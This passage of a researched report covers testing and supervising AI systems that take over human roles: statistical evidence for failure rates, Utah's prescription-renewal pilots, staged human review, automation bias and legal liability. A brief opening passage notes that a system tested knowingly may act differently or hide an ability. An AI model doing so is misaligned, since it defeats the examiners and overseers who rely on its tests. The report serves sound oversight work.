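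A pass is weaker evidence of good conduct when the system can easily tell that it is being tested. Failures are still informative, because a system that knowingly breaks a rule in front of an examiner can hardly be trusted alone. The problem is smaller for skills, because knowing that someone is watching doesn't enable a system to calculate a dose correctly, although it might try harder or hide an ability. Examiners can make a test harder to recognise by using real records with the names changed, ordinary working hours and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. They can also compare the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on real work that it has no reason to think anyone will examine.

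### The duties that are hardest to test

Researchers have started to test whether agents notice what needs doing. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a generator that creates a simulated organisation with tasks hidden in its records, then places an always-on agent in one employee's workspace. The agent has to discover the tasks as well as complete them. Such a test could show whether a pharmacy system notices three odd orders from the same new doctor, if the examiner thought to include them. It can't measure whether the system notices things the examiner never imagined, so people would still need to watch it on a real ward.

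CoworkerBench tests how well agents take over work, because they inherit promises and unfinished conversations from whoever held the post before. To test how well a system hands work over to someone else, a hospital could give its notes to a day pharmacist who knows nothing else about the night, and see which patients the pharmacist would have neglected.

A test of whether an AI system will refuse a superior's dangerous instructions also needs to check that it accepts unusual instructions when they are justified. If the examiner only has a senior doctor insist on a dangerous dose, a system that refuses every senior doctor would pass. The test needs a matching case in which the doctor has a good reason for an unusual dose, and the system should accept it once the doctor explains.

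ORGWorld's long days and late-arriving tasks come close to a full shift, but passing a simulated day doesn't show how much an agent's work deteriorates as it gets busier. The hospital could run the same simulated night twice, once with a steady flow of orders and once with 40 extra orders after a coach crash. Comparing the system's mistakes on the orders common to both runs would show how much the extra work affected care for the patients who were already there.

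## How much testing a role needs

A hospital that has built such simulated nights must still decide how many the system has to pass. Ten nights in a row without a serious error would be weak evidence, because a system that makes a serious error on one night in twenty would manage that 60% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. Statisticians usually take that to mean a chance below 5%, so the highest rate the tester can't rule out satisfies:

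(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can exclude a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, not that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

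Utah chose to review 250 cases in one of its prescription-renewal pilots. Even if the reviewers found no errors, a review of that size could rule out only error rates above 1.2%. At a 1.2% rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 errors.

The best-known use of this calculation is RAND's. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse:

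3 ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the distance is calculated by dividing 3 by the highest acceptable death rate per mile, and the 3 becomes 4.7 after one death.

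Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in RAND's calculation. But the calculation assumes no deaths and a car that never changes, and Waymo has updated its software many times. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same formula as the stopping rule in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking. The rule holds only if the test driving also covers enough of the hazardous situations the car might meet, including ones nobody knows about yet.

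### What a whole role adds

An error rate that sounds low for one decision may be far too high for a shift. Suppose the night pharmacist's replacement makes one serious error per 1,000 decisions and takes 200 decisions a shift. The share of shifts with at least one serious error is:

1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18%

That is more than one night a week.

The hospital also needs to know where the errors occur. Its table has 40 cells, and a good result for checking prescriptions on a normal night is little evidence of how well the system challenges a doctor during a surge. Excluding an error rate above 0.1% in one cell takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If the hospital wants to give the system every cell it passes and leave the rest to people, 3,000 trials per cell are not enough, because a cell in which the system is slightly too dangerous has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If all 40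 cells were like that, the chance of at least one passing would be 87%.

To keep the total chance of such a mistake to 5%, the hospital can divide it equally among the cells:

0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, and ln 0.00125 ≈ −6.7

Each cell then needs about 6,700 clean trials, for a total of 268,000. In the hospital's plan, the system covers only 19 cells, which reduces the total to about 110,000.

The hospital could instead reject the whole system after one failure in any cell, in which case 3,000 trials per cell would be enough. But a system that made a serious error only once in 10,000 decisions, ten times better than required, would almost certainly be rejected, because it would fail about 12 times in the 120,000 trials. Allowing one failure per cell would be fairer to good systems, but each cell would need more trials.

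Trials of separate cells also miss mistakes that carry over from one duty to another, so a regulator could count whole shifts instead. Only the shifts would have to be independent, so decisions within a shift could affect one another. To rule out a rate above one serious error per 1,000 shifts, the system would have to complete about 3,000 shifts without a serious error, which would take about eight years of working every night in one post.

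Even eight years would include few of the nights that matter most. If a surge occurs twice a year, the hospital would see about 16, and 16 surges without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 17%.

### Why copies are not separate witnesses

Running the system in 100 hospitals at once would save time by collecting 3,000 shifts in a month. This works if the copies handle unrelated cases. For example, Waymo cars in Phoenix and Atlanta meet different pedestrians, so it is reasonable to add their miles together when counting ordinary crashes.

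Hospitals, however, may receive the same faulty update to a drug database or face the same shortage on the same night. If one copy then makes a mistake, the others probably will too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the total number of shifts, *m* is the number of copies working on the same night, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two of them. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The part in square brackets is the design effect. With 100 hospitals, 30 nights and a correlation of only 0.1:

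3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

By the rule of three, the clean month then excludes a failure rate above about 1.1% of shifts, rather than 0.1%.

A tester can't measure ρ from a clean record, because seeing whether failures cluster requires some failures. The regulator would have to assume a value based on what the hospitals have in common. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a tester should sometimes have less confidence after a perfect record than after a few failures. Isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas an unbroken run of successes might itself be a cluster.

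Correlation also affects what happens after approval, because the same fault can appear at once in many copies of a system. This is called a common-mode failure. If 100 human pharmacists each make a serious error on one night in 1,000, independently of one another, the chance that five or more err on the same night is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that 100 copies of a system all work perfectly for 999 nights and all make a serious error on the thousandth. The average error rate is the same, but the copies could poison 100 patients in one night and overwhelm the people who would normally help. A 30-night trial would have a 97% chance of missing the fault.

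Human staff mostly avoid all making the same error because they trained in different places, get tired on different nights and remember different past mistakes. But a misprint in a standard dosing table could still mislead all of them.

Waymo had a small version of this problem in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone on a California freeway. Another car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every city. It was the second such pause of the year, and the corrections made after the first had not stopped cars from entering construction zones. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results could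 not have ruled out this fault.

Having a second AI system check the first may not solve the hospital's problem, because different programs often fail on the same inputs. If each system missed one dangerous order in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a million. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Language models can also miss the same mistake, as most of CoworkerBench's AI graders did with the unauthorised offer of airtime.

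### The limit of testing

Some safety targets are so strict that no practical amount of testing can confirm them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, a limit ten times stricter than aviation's for catastrophic failures. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

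Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. At the same rate of improvement, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also showed that developers cannot avoid this testing by writing several versions of a program and assuming they fail independently, because testing that assumption would take just as long.

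The AI system replacing the night pharmacist has a much easier target. One serious error per 1,000 ten-hour shifts is one per 10,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. They also describe an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than real time. If the AI system could complete a simulated night in 20 minutes, one machine could run 3,000 nights in six weeks.

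Someone would still have to judge whether each decision was right. At 200 decisions a night, 3,000 nights would produce 600,000. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each would need 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. AI graders could do most of this work if pharmacists wrote the checks in advance, but the hospital would then need to know how often the graders were wrong.

### Ways to need fewer trials

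One way to learn faster is to count less serious failures, which happen more often. RAND's estimate of the test miles needed falls from 275 million for deaths to 3.9 million for reported injuries. Waymo now has a strong record on crashes that cause serious injury or death, with about three over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58.

Less serious failures can help estimate the rate of serious ones only if the two are related in a known way. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crashes in driverless and human-driven cars, points out that unequal reductions like these change the mix of crashes. A ratio of injuries to deaths taken from human drivers may therefore be wrong for automated cars. Similarly, a pharmacy system might rarely send a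 dose late but occasionally send ten times the right amount.

Records of minor failures must also specify what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. The paper shows that if a log doesn't record the type of each failure, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret it cautiously. A hospital's log should separate needless calls to doctors from overdoses that the system let through.

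Simulation can make rare events common. A tester might put a coach crash in half of the simulated nights and then weight the results to match real frequencies. If surges happen on 1% of nights, the overall failure rate is 1% of the rate on surge nights plus 99% of the rate on other nights. This simple form of importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of trials, but the tester has to know how often surges really happen. A mistake in the simulator would also affect every run, as with the simulated pedestrians.

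A developer can sometimes remove a type of failure by design. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that engineers cannot yet prove that a machine-learning system is correct, but can put a simpler safety system around it and verify that by ordinary methods. For example, the drug cabinet could have a fixed limit on how much morphine it releases, which engineers could check completely without 3,000 nights of trials. However, such a rule can only block wrong actions, so it wouldn't help if the system failed to call a doctor.

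### Counting what was known before the test

RAND's calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one of Zhao's co-authors objects that any developer would take precautions that already give some confidence in the vehicle. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include that earlier confidence without exaggerating it.

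The assessor begins by stating how confident they are, before the trial, that the failure rate is below a very good level, ε. Call that confidence θ. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits. If there are no failures, this means supposing that the system either fails at exactly the rate ε or is just worse than the permitted limit, *p*. The starting odds that it is good are θ to (1 − θ). Each clean shift multiplies those odds by about e<sup>*p* − ε</sup>, because a good system is slightly more likely to produce one. The assessor reaches 95% confidence when the odds are 19 to 1, which takes:

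*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (*p* − ε)

Suppose the limit is one serious error per 1,000 shifts and the very good level is 100 times lower.

| Confidence before the trial | Clean shifts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,200 |
| 50% | About 3,000 |
| 90% | About 750 |
| 95% | None |

Someone who starts 90% confident needs about two years of nights instead of eight. Under the same assumptions, RAND's 275 million miles fall to about 69 million.

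The last row of the table shows the danger, because a person who is confident enough at the start needs no trial at all. Any reduction in testing is safe only if that initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it partly on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be sound. Nuclear engineers may have such a record for protection systems, but hospitals have hardly any for AI pharmacists, and a developer's own confidence is a poor substitute. Assessors should also be careful with results from earlier versions, since *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

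Testing can be futile if the assessor starts with little confidence in the system and doubts that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao found that, in that case, even favourable results eventually reduce confidence if it starts below a certain level. A regulator should therefore ask to see the design evidence before a long trial starts.

### Comparing the system with people

An equivalence standard seems to avoid the need for an absolute limit. This helps when the system is much better than the people it replaces, but it makes testing harder when the two are close, since small differences are hard to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would usually take about 11 billion miles of driving, and showing a 5% reduction would take 215 billion.

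The human rate is also uncertain. Even for driving, where governments have collected data for decades, about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to an estimate that Waymo uses. Outsiders can at least make their own comparisons. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

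A hospital has much less evidence. If its records show one serious error by the night pharmacist in eight years, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 520 nights to one in 115,000. The records also omit errors that nobody noticed. The hospital could get a better comparison by giving the system and several pharmacists the same invented orders, some with deliberate mistakes. It would have to do this during shifts that seem ordinary, because people who know they are being tested may take more care.

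### The reply from human licensing

It may seem unreasonable to require software to work 3,000 nights without an error before it is certified, since human pharmacists don't have to do this to get a licence.

A licensing board can accept less evidence from a new clinician because thousands of earlier graduates with similar training have worked for decades. The board starts with high confidence, so a supervised period needs to add only a little. If the board is wrong about her, the damage is mostly limited to the patients she sees.

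The same reply works for an AI system if regulators have a record of similar systems in similar posts, and if its failures are about as independent of one another as those of different people. It also works against a regulator who demands proof of a far lower error rate than people achieve. Kalra and Paddock warn that failing to recognise a safer system is a serious error too, because people continue to suffer from the risks it would have reduced.

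The evidence a regulator demands should depend on how many posts the approval covers, because one decision can put an untried system in hundreds of them. Suppose a system has an undiscovered fault that causes a serious error on 1% of nights. That would mean about four errors a year in one hospital but about 1,100 across 300 hospitals, possibly in clusters. The regulator could approve the system for three hospitals on evidence that would be too weak for 300, and those three would provide almost 1,100 shifts of further evidence in their first year.

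## Letting a system start under supervision

Those first three hospitals would be trying an unproven system on real patients, so a pharmacist should check its work at the start. Regulators can arrange this through staged authorisation, widening a system's permission in steps as it shows acceptable results under supervision. Doctors train this way during residency, and several proposals for licensing clinical AI copy the idea. Utah has been trying it since January 2026 with software that renews prescriptions.

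### How the stages work

A system first takes an entry test on simulated or past cases, which only has to show that it is safe enough to try with a supervisor. It then works under close supervision until it reaches a gate, where the regulator compares its results with pass marks chosen in advance. If the results are good enough, the system may do more with less checking. If they later get worse, it goes back to an earlier stage. For the night pharmacist's replacement, the plan might look like this:

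| Stage | What happens | What the next gate should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | The system works through simulated nights | Serious errors, and whether it calls someone when it should |
| Approval first | A pharmacist approves each action before it takes effect | How harmful the rejected actions would have been, and how many bad ones she missed |
| Review afterwards | The system acts, and a pharmacist reviews every decision the next morning | What happened to patients, and doubtful cases the system failed to flag |
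| Sampling | The system acts, and a pharmacist reviews some decisions | Whether the results stay as good |

The check before each new stage should test whatever protection that stage removes. While a pharmacist approves every order, for example, she can stop a bad one before it reaches a patient. Before ending this full review, the hospital needs to know how many bad orders she stopped and how many she missed. Once she reviews only a sample, the hospital will find most mistakes only if the system flags its own doubtful cases, so it should first check that the system does this.

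The hospital also needs a rule for when to restore full review. Suppose it tolerates an average of two moderate errors a month. Six or more would be a reasonable trigger, because chance alone would produce that many in about 1.7% of months, or about once in five years, even if the system was still performing acceptably. If the true rate tripled to six a month, the count would reach the trigger in about 55% of months. A serious error should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly count.

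### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah runs a programme that temporarily exempts companies from particular rules so that they can test AI. Under this programme, the state's licensing division promised not to take action against the company Doctronic for letting its software renew prescriptions, as long as the company follows its safety plan. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by both sides in October 2025. The agreement is explicitly not an endorsement or approval, so Utah has not certified the software.

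To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have new side effects, allergies or illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew controlled drugs.

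Renewing prescriptions is only one of a physician's duties, and the pilot covers a narrow version of it. When a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets, a family doctor might notice that she sounds breathless and ask her to come in. The software asks about symptoms, but a physician still has to examine her, work out what is wrong and change the treatment.

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every decision.

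Sources also disagree about what the 250 refers to. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class", according to a repost by Awesome Capital (2026). *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives a similar account. The signed agreement states the number twice, both times as the first 250 patients, with no mention of drug classes. The agreement's wording binds Doctronic unless the state has changed it in writing.

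The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals. Counting patients in total lets the software leave the first phase with almost no record on some drugs. If one patient in fifty took a blood thinner, physicians would have checked about five patients on blood thinners.

The gates are vague. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing scores. One measure is the share of requests the software approves, which could rise because the software had improved or because it was approving requests it shouldn't. The state can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but the agreement has no rule for when to return to an earlier phase, such as the one in which physicians approve every renewal.

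### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% to a physician, who considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

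Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so if it kept to the agreement, the results cover no more than 250 patients. There could be more cases than patients, because some patients renewed more than one drug. If there were 250 cases, the software would have recommended 180 renewals and physicians would have agreed with about 164, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Physicians would have endorsed about 48 of the 70 escalations, which is consistent with a true rate between 57% and 78%.

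Whenever the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the software's favor because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned. If second physicians had reviewed every case and also questioned 9% of them, only about 85% of the renewals would have satisfied both. However, in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, State of Utah officials reported that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

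A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a dispensing record leaves out recent blood tests, new diagnoses and notes from hospital visits. If a patient forgot to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the software and the physician could both approve a renewal that they would have rejected with the full record. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, while allowing them to refuse both. It argued that doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without full records. The comparison is fair for judging whether the pilot is unusually risky, but agreement between the software and a physician is not good evidence of safety when both lack relevant information.

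Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. They said that people who renew without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live.

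The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data. The state and the board later formed a joint working group.

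The state's answer is reasonable for the first phase, when a physician can prevent most of the harm the software could do. But it does not settle what should happen next, which was much of the doctors' concern. The American College of Physicians argued in its own letter that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe for independent use. Reviewers can agree with the software for months because nearly all the cases are easy.

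Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar who advises the state on healthcare AI, is concerned about scope creep. According to TechTarget's summary of her argument in JAMA Health Forum, once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it received at first.

The agreement provides some protection, because Doctronic may renew only drugs on the list and any change to the plan has to be in writing. But under the plan, the company is also expected to keep improving the software, including by training it on clinical outcomes. One of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called some escalations overcautious. The software used in the third phase may therefore differ from what physicians checked in the first, and the agreement does not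 require a changed version to return to an earlier phase.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new work includes prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and outside evaluators will assess it (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

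The acne pilot goes furthest, because it lets the company Nolla Health use AI to write a patient's first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only treatments that patients put on their skin. Starting a treatment still differs from renewing one, because Nolla's software has to tell acne from other rashes, whereas a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment before Doctronic's software renews a drug.

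Utah seems to have learned from its first agreement, with Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), with Nolla, provides for state-vetted auditors. Nolla's 12-month period also starts only when its product is available to customers. Doctronic's period started when the parties signed, more than two months before launch, though its agreement allows an extension of up to a year.

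The state now has about 40 more proposals to evaluate. If each followed Doctronic's plan, physicians would review a total of 50,000 patients' cases before the pilots moved to sampling. At five minutes per case, that would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two physicians. The cost is modest for a state, but each pilot covers only a small part of a physician's role.

### Britain's L-plates

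The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has recommended a similar approach for Britain. It advised letting AI agents progress as professionals do, and in September 2026 it proposed a kind of "L-plate" for them. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations in October. The MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). In the foreword, the commission's chairs write that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight.

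Learner drivers in Britain must display a red L, called an L-plate, to warn other drivers to leave more room. They must also have an experienced driver in the car. A hospital could treat an AI pharmacist the same way, labeling its advice so that nurses know to question it and keeping a human pharmacist ready to step in. Utah already requires something like the L-plate. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which prescription renewals came from AI, and the pharmacists can send any of those renewals to a physician.

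The comparison with learner drivers is less helpful for deciding when supervision should end. A learner takes a test with a known pass mark, given by an examiner who didn't teach them. British regulators will have to decide who examines an AI agent and what counts as a pass, both of which Utah's first agreement left vague.

### Whether supervisors really check

Supervisors may start approving by habit, especially when a system is usually right. The Utah policy memorandum describes a similar habit in ordinary clinics, where a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of renewal requests with little review of each patient's recent results. A physician who did the same in an AI pilot would record a high rate of agreement with the system.

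Experiments suggest that wrong advice from AI can also mislead people who are trying to check it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast images with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Checking a prescription is different from reading an image, but the physician, like the radiologists, sees the recommendation before deciding.

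As a system improves, its supervisor can become worse at catching the errors that remain. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, but 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. If the same is true of prescriptions, a pharmacist who sees one bad order a month will miss a larger share of bad orders than one who sees several a day.

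Utah's first results show little sign that physicians were approving renewals out of habit. They asked for more information on 9% of the recommended renewals and rejected nearly a third of the escalations as unnecessary. But they had plenty of time, since the pilot averaged little more than one new patient a day if it stayed within 250 patients over seven months. They also knew that the state was watching. The results are therefore little evidence of how carefully the same physicians would review 300 renewals in a morning.

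A hospital can measure how well its supervisors catch errors by planting some. Suppose it slips 40 faulty orders into the queue over several months, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and the pharmacist catches 24, or 60%. If she also caught nine real errors in that time, there were probably about 15, and about six got through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. For some orders, the hospital could also hide the system's recommendation until the pharmacist has decided, to see how much the recommendation influences her.

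Utah may write a standard for review into law. On 24 November its AI office posted a draft bill for the 2027 session that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The first phase of the Doctronic pilot could meet that definition, but the second could not, because the physician reviews each renewal only after it has gone out. The rule would stop a company from presenting later review as equivalent to approval, but it can't make a tired reviewer pay attention, so the state would still need to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

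### What a short trial will miss

Even a perfect supervisor can judge only the cases that come up. Finding no errors in Utah's first 250 renewals would, as calculated earlier, rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Suppose one renewal in 5,000 would put a patient in hospital. The chance of such a case appearing is about 5% in the first 250 renewals and 22% in the first 1,250, after which physicians review only a sample.

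Sampling then makes rare mistakes harder to find. If the software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Doctronic's plan adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the software has already flagged those as difficult. Reviewers are more likely to find its worst mistakes among the renewals it approved for patients who are old, take many drugs or were recently in hospital. The hospital could review every renewal for those patients and sample the rest.

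The early safety record is reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to make the software misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the state judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. Their work shows why a regulator shouldn't just wait for rare events, because on the first day of a trial a tester can invent a confused patient with failing kidneys and two conflicting prescriptions.

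### When easy duties do not predict hard ones

Utah deliberately started with easy cases. The drug list leaves out injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, and clinicians who advised the state had several riskier drugs removed before launch. This protects patients, but it means a good record offers little evidence about the drugs left out. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, but it should have to collect new evidence for them.

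Performance can differ even between duties in the same appointment. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Part of the gap may be harmless, since several illnesses call for the same treatment. Still, a regulator who saw only the treatment figure would have badly overestimated how often the two agreed on the diagnosis. In the CoworkerBench results described earlier, agents similarly did much better at the work itself than at discretion towards colleagues.

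The state's May memorandum proposed treating some drugs within the same duty differently. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, would be removed from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding and send any patient who reported one to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician by about day 90. The state later reported removing one drug and clarifying the process for others.

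A hospital could do the same with its table of duties and conditions, setting a separate stage of supervision for each cell. Within a few months, the AI pharmacist might reach the stage where people review only a sample of its routine prescription checks. But surges, such as those after coach crashes, are so rare that the on-call pharmacist will probably still be called in for them for years.

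## Who answers for the duties a person used to hold

An on-call pharmacist who comes in during a surge may discover that the system sent out a dangerous dose an hour earlier. Somebody has to explain that dose and compensate the patient. If the hospital still had a night pharmacist, she would be the first person legally answerable for it.

Many laws place duties on whoever holds a particular post. American aviation rules give the pilot in command direct responsibility for the aircraft and the final say over it. Under the international convention on safety at sea, a ship's master who learns of people in distress nearby must normally go to help them. American law makes doctors responsible for prescribing controlled drugs properly and gives the pharmacists who dispense them a corresponding responsibility.

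When an AI system replaces a person, the person's legal duties remain, but there may be nobody left to perform them. If a crewless cargo ship picks up a distress call, its owner could argue that the duty to help belongs to a master and that the ship has none. A working group at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, concluded that every autonomous ship should still have a human master, who might work on shore. That would keep somebody answerable, but a master on shore couldn't physically pull anyone from the water.

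Lawmakers and regulators have also tried making the developer answerable, or an organisation that runs the system, or a professional who supervises it.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, it must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a developer can't pass the test by relying on the person inside to catch the vehicle's mistakes.

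Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which could be its manufacturer. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the test's standard, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the entity as responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a car runs a red light, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw its authorisation, which may cover every car of that type. This is a far heavier penalty than a human driver would face.

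The UK Parliament gave the "user-in-charge", the person sitting at the controls while a car drives itself, immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, so she commits no offence if it speeds. For most other purposes the law still treats her as the driver. She must not be drunk, and she commits an offence if she lets the car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that she chooses to leave.

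Some cars will be able to require the user to take over. The car must give a warning that she can perceive and enough time to prepare, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. Her immunity from liability ends when that time runs out. But the car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to, she is not liable for what it does as a result.

When nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under the Act, this operator should have general responsibility for "the detection of, and response to, problems". That covers part of what a taxi driver does without being asked, such as noticing that something is wrong. Using a driverless car without an authorised system and a licensed operator is an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

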